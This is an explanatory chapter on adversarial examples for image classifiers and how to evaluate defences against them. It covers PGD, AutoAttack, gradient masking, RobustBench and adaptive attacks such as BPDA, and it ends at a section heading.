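# Evaluating defences against adversarial examples and scoring defence competitions

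## Adversarial examples and what a defence claims

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the usual example, a model labels a photograph correctly, but mislabels it after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. A defence is a model, or an addition to a model, meant to answer correctly despite such changes. Researchers mainly test defences on image classifiers, though the same problem affects malware detectors, spam filters and speech recognition.

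The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took a trained network and an image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that made the network output that label. The search succeeded for every image they tried. Random noise of the same size does far less harm. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, they added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero.

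An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and non-targeted if any wrong label will do. Non-targeted attacks are easier to carry out, so they are harder to defend against. However, on data with many similar classes, a non-targeted success may mean little. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the example of a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman. For this reason, the paper uses randomly chosen target labels in its attacks on defences for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

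To say exactly how slight a change must be, researchers choose a distance and set a limit on it. The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Two distances are common:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. A budget of ε lets the attacker move every pixel, but none by more than ε.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

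Budgets measured in different distances can't be compared directly. If an attacker moves each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1 and the L2 distance is 2.8. Budgets also depend on the pixel scale. Some papers measure pixels from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so ε = 8 on the first scale is the same budget as ε = 0.031 on the second.

Real attackers need not respect limits of this kind. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call them highly limited as a model of actual threats, but defend their use because a model that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly also fail under realistic ones. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark of defences, likewise treats robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

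Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered inputs that a defended model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage of inputs that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. The threat model is the full statement of what the attacker may change, know and query.

### From a hand-worked attack to PGD

Suppose a classifier reads three numbers, multiplies them by the weights 2, −1 and 3, and adds up the results. It answers "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The input (0.2, 0.5, 0.2) scores 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.5, so the classifier answers "cat". An attacker may change each number by at most 0.1. To lower the score, the attacker decreases the first and third numbers, which have positive weights, and increases the second, which has a negative weight. The new input (0.1, 0.6, 0.1) scores 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.1, so the classifier answers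 "dog".

The score fell by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6, which is the largest drop possible within the budget. Of the eight ways to move all three numbers by exactly 0.1, only this one flips the answer. The effect grows with the number of inputs. With 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 2 and the same starting score of 0.5, a change of 0.0004 per pixel is enough to flip the answer.

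Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, carried this reasoning over to neural networks. A network has no single weight per pixel, but it does have a loss L, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong, and the gradient of the loss shows for each pixel which direction raises it. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

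x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's parameters. For a linear classifier, the formula gives exactly the answer worked out by hand. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. On one type of neural network classifying all ten digits, it produced 89.4% error. Goodfellow and his co-authors concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against that explanation, because the networks it tested were less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

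Where the loss curves, though, one large step can land in the wrong place. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which for an ℓ∞ budget moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, note that PGD differs from the older basic iterative method, or iterative FGSM, only in this random start.

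Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. For several images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different points but reached nearly the same loss. They conjectured from these experiments that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they said that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

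### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD both need the gradients of the model under attack, which not every attacker can get. Threat models differ a good deal on this point, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, complain that the field has defined attacker knowledge so loosely that published attacks are hard to compare. Four levels cover most of the cases:

- An oblivious attacker does not know that there is a defence and attacks the undefended model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) uses the name "zero-knowledge adversary".
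- A transfer-only attacker may know of the defence but cannot send it any inputs. This attacker computes adversarial examples on other models and hopes that they carry over.
- An attacker with queries can send inputs to the defended model and see its answers, sometimes with probabilities and sometimes only the label. The answers can serve to train an imitation of the model, or to estimate its gradients.
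- A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and the defence, including the trained parameters. The one exception is any random value that the defence draws at test time: the attacker knows how the defence draws it, but not what it will be.

Transfer works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues computed adversarial examples on one MNIST network and fed them to another with smaller layers, which misclassified 20.3% of them. Larger random noise caused it no errors. Kurakin and colleagues report that the transfer rate ranges from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. Attackers can raise the rate by looking for changes that fool several of their own models at once.

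Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should assume a white-box attacker. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a key is public. A defender may keep a secret, such as fresh random values, only if it is easy to replace and impossible to work out from the system's outputs, which rules out a secret algorithm. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an oblivious attacker as a bare minimum that doesn't show whether the defence will withstand later attacks.

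### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to train the model on adversarial examples. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, training looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ ranges over all changes within the budget and E is the average over the training data. In practice PGD stands in for the inner maximum: at each step the trainer attacks the current model, then adjusts the model to classify the results correctly. The choice of attack matters. Goodfellow and his co-authors had trained with FGSM and cut their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry's group found that, at large budgets, networks trained this way had no robustness to PGD. Training with PGD held up better, at the price of a larger network and some clean accuracy. Models trained for one kind of change may also remain weak against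 others.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) proposes training a model partly on adversarial examples computed on other, fixed models. The method addresses a fault in an ImageNet classifier trained on single-step attacks. A white-box single-step attack gave that classifier a 26.6% error rate, but the same attack computed on an unrelated, undefended network and transferred gave 36.3%, even though the white-box attack uses more knowledge of the classifier. Training had distorted the gradients near each image without removing the adversarial examples, a fault known as gradient masking. A model in training cannot distort the gradients of the fixed models. For a second, larger classifier, ensemble adversarial training cut the worst error under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, while clean error rose only from 19.8% to 20.2%. Stronger white-box attacks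 still succeeded about as often as before.

### How a complete claim reads

A claim of robustness that anyone can check names the dataset, the distance, the budget, the attacker's knowledge and the accuracy. Mądry and colleagues supply all of these for their classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Against a white-box attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, it kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, and its clean accuracy was 87.3%. They also report weaker attacks on the same classifier:

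| Attack | Model on which the attacker computed it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The defended model (white-box) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The defended model (white-box) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The defended model (white-box) | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy (transfer) | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with ordinary training (transfer) | 86.0% |

Without stating what the attacker knows, someone could advertise this classifier as either 46% or 86% robust, and both figures would accurately report an experiment. The claim should also include clean accuracy, because a defence can gain robustness by giving up some of it. With ordinary training, a network of this kind reached 95.2% clean accuracy.

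Critics of a defence must also keep to its stated limits. If a defence is claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of size up to 1.5, an adversarial example of size 2, or one that is small only in ℓ∞ distance, may be worth knowing about, but Carlini and colleagues would not count it as a break.

### Why attacks give only an upper bound

Testers ordinarily measure a classifier's accuracy by drawing a few thousand images of the kind it will meet in use and counting the errors, which gives a result close to the true error rate. Robust accuracy cannot be measured this way, because it depends on the worst permitted change to each image rather than a typical one. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, each number can take up to 17 values, so the number of permitted variants of a single image can run to more than 3,700 digits. Random sampling reveals little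 about the worst of them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an attacker searches for it directly.

Nobody can check every variant of an image, so testers run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. At the CIFAR-10 rates above, the classifier gets 873 of 1,000 test images right before the attack and 458 after it. PGD has found an adversarial example for each of the 415 it no longer gets right. The remaining 458 may have no adversarial examples, or PGD may have missed them. The measured 45.8% is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which could be as low as zero. A stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains. If the testers had stopped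 at FGSM, they would have reported 56.1% for the same classifier. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound (certified robustness), and such proofs are impractical for most large networks.

The gap between the bound and the true robustness can be very large. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) then wrote three new attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks, so the defence's robustness had been close to nil all along. Bounds from PGD can also be much too high. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) used a different type of attack on an adversarially trained MNIST classifier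 and obtained a bound over 22 percentage points lower than that from a heavy run of PGD.

Robustness is therefore harder to prove than to refute. One attack that works within the threat model refutes the claim, whereas proving it requires showing that no attack can succeed, which a list of failed attacks does not do. Failed attacks are still some evidence of robustness when the attackers try hard to succeed. Athalye and colleagues set out to break a group of recent defences, including adversarial training with PGD, and measured 47% accuracy for that defence on CIFAR-10, close to the figure originally published. This is good evidence for the defence, although 47% is again only an upper bound on its accuracy under attack.

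## Testing a defence with known attacks

A known attack is a published attack that the tester runs as it stands, without rewriting it for the defence under test. Most evaluations begin with known attacks, because the code already exists and anyone can compare the results with those for other defences. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the claim. Before running anything, the tester writes it down in full, with the limits that the defence's designers stated.
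2. Choose a suite of attacks that work in different ways. Several versions of PGD share the same weaknesses, so a defence that stops one may stop them all.
3. Run each attack to convergence, that is, until further steps no longer lower the accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on the defence. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, since a defence that only makes an attack ten times slower is no more robust.
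4. Count an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack.
5. Check that the attacks worked. An attack that fails because of a bad step size produces the same high accuracy as one that fails because the defence is good.

The *RobustBench* tutorial illustrates the counting in step 4 with 50 CIFAR-10 images. An adversarially trained model classifies 46 of them correctly before any attack. One attack finds adversarial examples for 19 of the 46, which leaves 27. Another attack, run only on those 27, finds one more, which leaves 26. The per-image worst-case accuracy is therefore 26 out of 50, or 52%. An ordinary PGD attack on the same images leaves an accuracy of 58%. Averaging the accuracies under the different attacks would have given a figure higher than 52%, because an image that one attack breaks still counts as correct under the attacks that fail on it.

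### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the standard suite, which combines four attacks. Croce and Hein designed it to have no settings for the tester to choose, because badly tuned attacks were a common cause of inflated robustness results.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD with an automatic step size (Auto-PGD). Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and its results depend heavily on that choice. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other, and shortens the step as it goes. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

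- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

After halving the step, the attack goes back to the point with the highest loss and continues from there. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the usual loss function, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models.

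The usual loss function is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each class. If three classes have logits 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct, then p is 0.84 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change how the model classifies any image, but in this example it reduces the probabilities of the wrong classes to about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, which single precision rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero, so PGD's steps don't change the image.

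Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −( z_y − largest wrong logit ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = −2/3, and it stays −2/3 after the multiplication by 100. One Auto-PGD attack in the suite uses cross-entropy. The other uses a targeted form of DLR with a slightly different denominator. It targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

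The remaining two attacks, FAB and Square Attack, work differently. FAB is a minimum-perturbation attack. It looks for the smallest change that makes the model answer wrongly, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. It also aims at nine classes in turn. Square Attack is a query attack that tries random changes to square patches of the image, keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake, and stops after 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by making them useless. An image that survives the whole suite has withstood 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

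Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which the original testers had obtained using PGD with 180 restarts, an attack that takes far more computation.

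Their results also show why the suite needs four attacks. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of five CIFAR-10 classifiers, all with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8 on the 0–255 scale. One is the adversarially trained model from Mądry's group, and the others come from papers led by Pang (2020), Wang (2019), Chan (2020) and Xiao (2020).

| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
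|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |
| Wang | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.60 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.50 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |

On Mądry's model, the three gradient-based attacks give robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. On each of the other models, at least one attack fails badly. A tester using only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would have measured 89% robust accuracy for Pang's model, when the true figure is zero. FAB found no adversarial examples for Xiao's model. For Wang's model, the four attacks together give a lower robust accuracy than any one of them alone, because they succeed on different images.

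AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so a difference between two scores cannot come from one tester tuning the attacks better. Small departures from the settings affect the score. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one of its models has 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

The gap of almost nine points in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* comes from replacing the suite with a single attack, but trimming the suite also affects scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the runs from 100 steps to 40, which raises its accuracies by about 0.5 points over the standard ones. This does no harm when every model in a comparison is tested the same way, but it would mislead anyone who compared the results with published AutoAttack scores, where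 half a point can separate neighbouring ranks.

For some models, adding attacks to the suite barely increases its success. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tested its main model with a version of AutoAttack extended with more attacks. This took more than five times as much computation and raised the attack's success by only 0.08%.

### Gradient masking

Most known attacks follow gradients, so they fail against gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless but leaves the adversarial examples in place. When the design of a defence makes this unavoidable, Athalye and colleagues speak of obfuscated gradients. Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on them. They name three sources:

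- Non-differentiable steps. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one decimal place. A change from 0.42 to 0.43 has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, although a change from 0.44 to 0.46 moves the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5. Numerical errors can spoil gradients in the same way.
- Randomness. If a defence transforms each image at random before classifying it, a gradient computed for one draw may point in the wrong direction for the next. Attackers deal with this by averaging over many draws (expectation over transformation).
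- Very deep computation. Some defences pass the image through a network again and again before classifying it. The gradient is then a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 to about 4 × 10¹⁷, and neither number is of any use to an attack.

Designers can mask gradients without meaning to. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, researchers have found gradient masking even in TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, with certain batch sizes, learning rates and other settings. A tester therefore cannot rule it out from a description of the defence alone.

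### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. Each one contradicts something that must hold for a competent attack.

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack has every option that a one-step attack has, and can correct its course along the way. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a point where the loss is higher than at all neighbouring points but still too low to change the answer.
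- A black-box attack, made without access to the model's gradients, does better than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows and could run the same attack. If ignoring the gradients gives better results, the gradients are misleading.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so every classifier should fall to 0%. Even a budget of half the pixel range lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, and a classifier can then get at most 10% right on ten equally common classes.
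- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. Adversarial examples usually make up a tiny part of the permitted changes, so blind search should be much worse than guided search. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points per image.
- A larger budget does not increase the attack's success. Every change permitted under a small budget is also permitted under a larger one, so success should never fall as the budget grows, and a much larger budget should bring clearly more success.

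Xiao's model in the table above shows the black-box sign because Square Attack left 20.44% accuracy, while the best gradient-based attack left 32.34%. *RobustBench* reports that running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced accuracy to 7.40%, compared with 52.4% in the original paper. Since then, AutoAttack has printed a warning whenever Square Attack reduces accuracy to more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks left.

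*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that the success of Auto-PGD on one classifier for voting data did not rise steadily with the budget ε. The classifiers were often so confident that they gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, and rounding errors made the gradients zero. A modified DLR loss solved the problem. By contrast, the accuracy of the main model in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* falls smoothly to 0% as the budget grows and levels off as the number of PGD steps increases, as expected.

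A defence that shows none of the signs may still have masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues say their list may not cover every case. But the checks take little effort, and a positive result means the measured accuracy is too high.

### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding, a defence that Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018 and Athalye and colleagues examined, shows how the black-box sign can expose a false result in a paper's own figures. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value is greater than k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The aim was to make the network respond less linearly to its input, following Goodfellow's explanation of adversarial examples. However, the encoding is also non-differentiable. Moving a pixel from 0.66 to 0.69 does not change the code, but moving it to 0.71 changes the seventh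 entry from 0 to 1.

Ordinary PGD does not work on such an encoding, so Buckman's group wrote their own white-box attack, which searched over the encoded values. They also used it for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, they measured 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training.

They also tried a transfer attack, in which they computed adversarial examples on an ordinary adversarially trained model, without the encoding, and fed them to the defended model. Its accuracy on these examples was 67%. A white-box attacker could have used the same examples, so the defence's true robust accuracy under the white-box threat model was at most 67%. The white-box attack had missed adversarial examples for at least 13 in every 100 images, so the 80% figure overstated the defence's robustness.

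Athalye and colleagues then attacked the model by replacing each jump with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, while keeping the real encoding when computing the model's answers. Accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding, so adding the encoding had made the model worse. They attributed this to training against a weak attack, which left the model vulnerable to a stronger one. Without adversarial training, the accuracy of the model with the encoding fell from 50% to 0%.

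The transfer attack was much weaker than the ramp attack, and the 67% accuracy measured with it still greatly overestimated the defence's robustness. But it required no understanding of the encoding and was enough to show that something was wrong. None of AutoAttack's four attacks is a transfer attack, so a tester who relies on AutoAttack should add one.

### RobustBench

RobustBench ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under any other attack that gives a lower figure. It has separate tables for different datasets and threat models, each with a fixed budget. With pixel values scaled to 0–1, the CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255 for ℓ∞ changes and 0.5 for ℓ2 changes, and the ImageNet budget is 4/255 for ℓ∞ changes. Anyone who enters a defence must have a public paper describing it and share the trained model, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers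 may temporarily list a result without the model, but they mark it as unverified.

Its rules exclude three kinds of defence, which correspond closely to the three sources of gradient masking:

- Models whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero, such as those that round their inputs. Testers would need either attacks without gradients, which are usually weaker, or a substitute gradient designed for each defence.
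- Randomised models. Averaging over draws often works but is not always enough. The same image may also be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, which means that robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

These rules may exclude some good defences. RobustBench accepts this because no standard test has proved reliable for these designs, and it promises to relax the rules if one does. Its package description lists the same three exclusions and includes models from 2024 in its tables.

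The benchmark has grown, but its entries are no longer recent. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 adversarially trained models in four of its tables. The largest table, for ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, had 98 models, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. None was published after 2024. Bunzel also found that the clean accuracy of these 98 models was, on average, 12 points below that of the best undefended classifier and about 7.6 points below that of undefended models with the same or similar architecture.

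*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports that altering the previous leader of the RobustBench table raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, which puts the altered model first by that measure. But the table gives the best known accuracy, and there the altered model ranks second with 73.10%, behind the original with 73.71%. The drop from 75.28% to 73.10% suggests that another evaluation found adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed, though the table does not name the attack.

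The design of MeanSparse makes this plausible. It replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with the average itself. Amini and colleagues note that the gradient through this step is zero for such values, so they add the step only after training. They also choose the width of the flattened range that gives the highest measured robustness, which could favour settings that weaken the attacks without making the model more robust. This does not prove that the altered model is worse, since the original may not have faced the same additional attack. But the gain of 1.57 points under AutoAttack is weak evidence of an improvement.

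### Where a known suite works and where it fails

Known attacks are good for screening. AutoAttack needs no tuning or knowledge of the defence, and a low score against it is enough to refute a claim of robustness. Croce and Hein recommend it as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. If the papers behind the 13 models that lost more than 10 points had included such a test, they would have reported much lower figures.

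A suite is also good for comparing models that work in similar ways. When the RobustBench paper came out, the top three CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ changes all used adversarial training. A further attack lowered their AutoAttack scores by at most 0.06 points, too little to affect the order. But a simple change to one attack lowered the score of Xiao's model by 11 points. AutoAttack's errors are small for the familiar type of defence but can be large for an unusual one, so a comparison between the two may be badly wrong.

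Some attacks are stronger than AutoAttack, even against adversarially trained models. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents an attack that chooses its target classes differently. It found adversarial examples for more images than AutoAttack did on every robust model tested on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with one that a program assembles from similar parts.

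A ranking under AutoAttack may also not hold against attackers who know less about the model. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested leading defences with black-box attacks and found that the model with the best AutoAttack result did worse than the other top models. That model combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Attackers who cannot see a model often compute their examples on ordinary classifiers, and those examples carry over to its ordinary classifier.

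The AutoAttack suite is too strong to be useful for comparing undefended models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many kinds of image classifier, found that AutoAttack brought nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, so it used weaker attacks for its main comparison.

The most serious limit is that the settings are fixed, so designers know which attacks their defence will face and can adjust it until those attacks fail, whether or not they intend to mask gradients. RobustBench therefore invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, which they design after the defence is final and with knowledge of how it works.

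## Writing an attack for the defence under test

The result of an adaptive attack applies only to the version of the defence that the evaluator attacked. If the designers later change the defence, someone has to attack the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to measuring a model on its test data, which also comes after all the adjustments.

Most adaptive attacks are PGD with one or two parts changed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences and wrote down how they found each attack, including the attempts that failed. Their method, combined with the per-image counting described earlier, comes to six steps:

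1. Read the paper and the code. The evaluator looks for reasons why the defence might still have adversarial examples. Where the paper and the code differ, the code matters more, because it determines how the model answers.
2. Find the part that makes the known attack fail. It helps to run the attack for longer, watch whether the loss rises, and look at the model's logits. In one defence, the largest logit was near 0 and the others near −200, a sign that cross-entropy would give poor gradients.
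3. Choose a loss. It should be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always makes a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can reach the highest possible value and still not fool the model.
4. Choose a path for the gradient. The gradient should pass through the whole defence, including any processing of the image before classification. If one part has no useful gradient, the evaluator replaces it with a smooth substitute. If no substitute works, a query attack may.
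5. Simplify. The evaluator drops every loss term and component that makes no difference, since each one is another place for mistakes.
6. Compare the new attack with the old ones on the same images. Per-image counting ensures that the combined result is never weaker than before. If an old attack breaks many images that the new one misses, the new attack still has a fault.

An evaluator usually goes through these steps several times, because each failed attack suggests what to change in the next.

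### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Many defences clean up an image before classifying it. If g is the clean-up step and f is an ordinary classifier, the defended model computes f(g(x)). When g has a useful gradient, the attacker can run PGD on f(g(x)). For clean-up steps without a useful gradient, such as rounding, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

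Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the model to get the answer and the loss. The backward pass works back from the loss to the input and multiplies by the slope of each step on the way. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the whole product is zero. BPDA keeps the real rounding in the forward pass, but replaces it in the backward pass with a smooth function that gives similar values. A clean-up step changes the image only a little, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The approximation is then

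∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

Suppose the three-number classifier from the first section, with weights 2, −1 and 3, has a defence that rounds each input number to one decimal place. The input is again (0.2, 0.5, 0.2), the budget is 0.1, and the attack moves each number by 0.04 per step.

1. In the forward pass, rounding leaves the input as it is. The score is 0.5, so the answer is "cat".
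2. In the backward pass, the gradient of the score with respect to the rounded numbers is (2, −1, 3). The true slope of the rounding would turn this into (0, 0, 0), and PGD would stop. BPDA passes (2, −1, 3) through unchanged.
3. To lower the score, the attack moves to (0.16, 0.54, 0.16). These numbers round back to (0.2, 0.5, 0.2), so the score is still 0.5.
4. The attack computes the same gradient again and moves to (0.12, 0.58, 0.12). These numbers round to (0.1, 0.6, 0.1), the score falls to −0.1, and the answer becomes "dog". Each number has moved by 0.08, which is within the budget.

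The real rounding has to stay in the forward pass, because otherwise the attacker is testing a different classifier. Suppose the input is (0.24, 0.46, 0.24), and the attacker moves each number by the full 0.1 to (0.14, 0.56, 0.14). The score is 0.14 without rounding, so the attack appears to have failed, but with rounding it is −0.1 and the attack has succeeded. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the awkward step in both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend (described below).

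BPDA also works for steps inside a network. The replacement can be any differentiable function close to the original, such as the ramp used to break thermometer encoding. Because each gradient is slightly wrong, the attack usually needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

Guo and colleagues proposed five image transformations as defences in 2018. Three were already familiar, namely cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, and JPEG compression. The fourth, total variance minimisation, drops random pixels and fills the gaps with a smooth reconstruction. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. The best defence kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest attack the group tried. Their white-box attacks failed, and they attributed much of this to random choices that the attacker could not see.

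Athalye and colleagues matched the attack to each transformation. They used BPDA with the identity function for colour reduction and JPEG compression, and averaged over random draws for cropping and rescaling. Total variance minimisation and quilting are both random and non-differentiable, so they combined the two techniques. The strongest defence's accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo's group considered, and every image received the wrong label the attacker had chosen. In a footnote, they allow that the defence may be stronger under a weaker threat model than white-box, where the attacker doesn't know exactly how the quilting works.

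PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses a second neural network that estimates how probable an image is. Before classification, it searches within the perturbation budget for a more probable version of the input, on the theory that adversarial examples are improbable images. Song's group reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031. They dismissed attacks on the complete system because the search has so many steps that gradients through it vanish and require too much computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating the search and reduced accuracy to 9%. They used a newer form of the probability network because a trained copy was available, so they didn't test exactly the original model. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

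Evaluators still use the method. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests image transformations as a defence for AI agents that shop on web pages. With JPEG compression, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA to attack through the compression. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drop is larger than the uncertainty in either figure. The 8.3% figure counts a page as correct only if the agent withstands both the original attack and the new ones, as in step 6 above.

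### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

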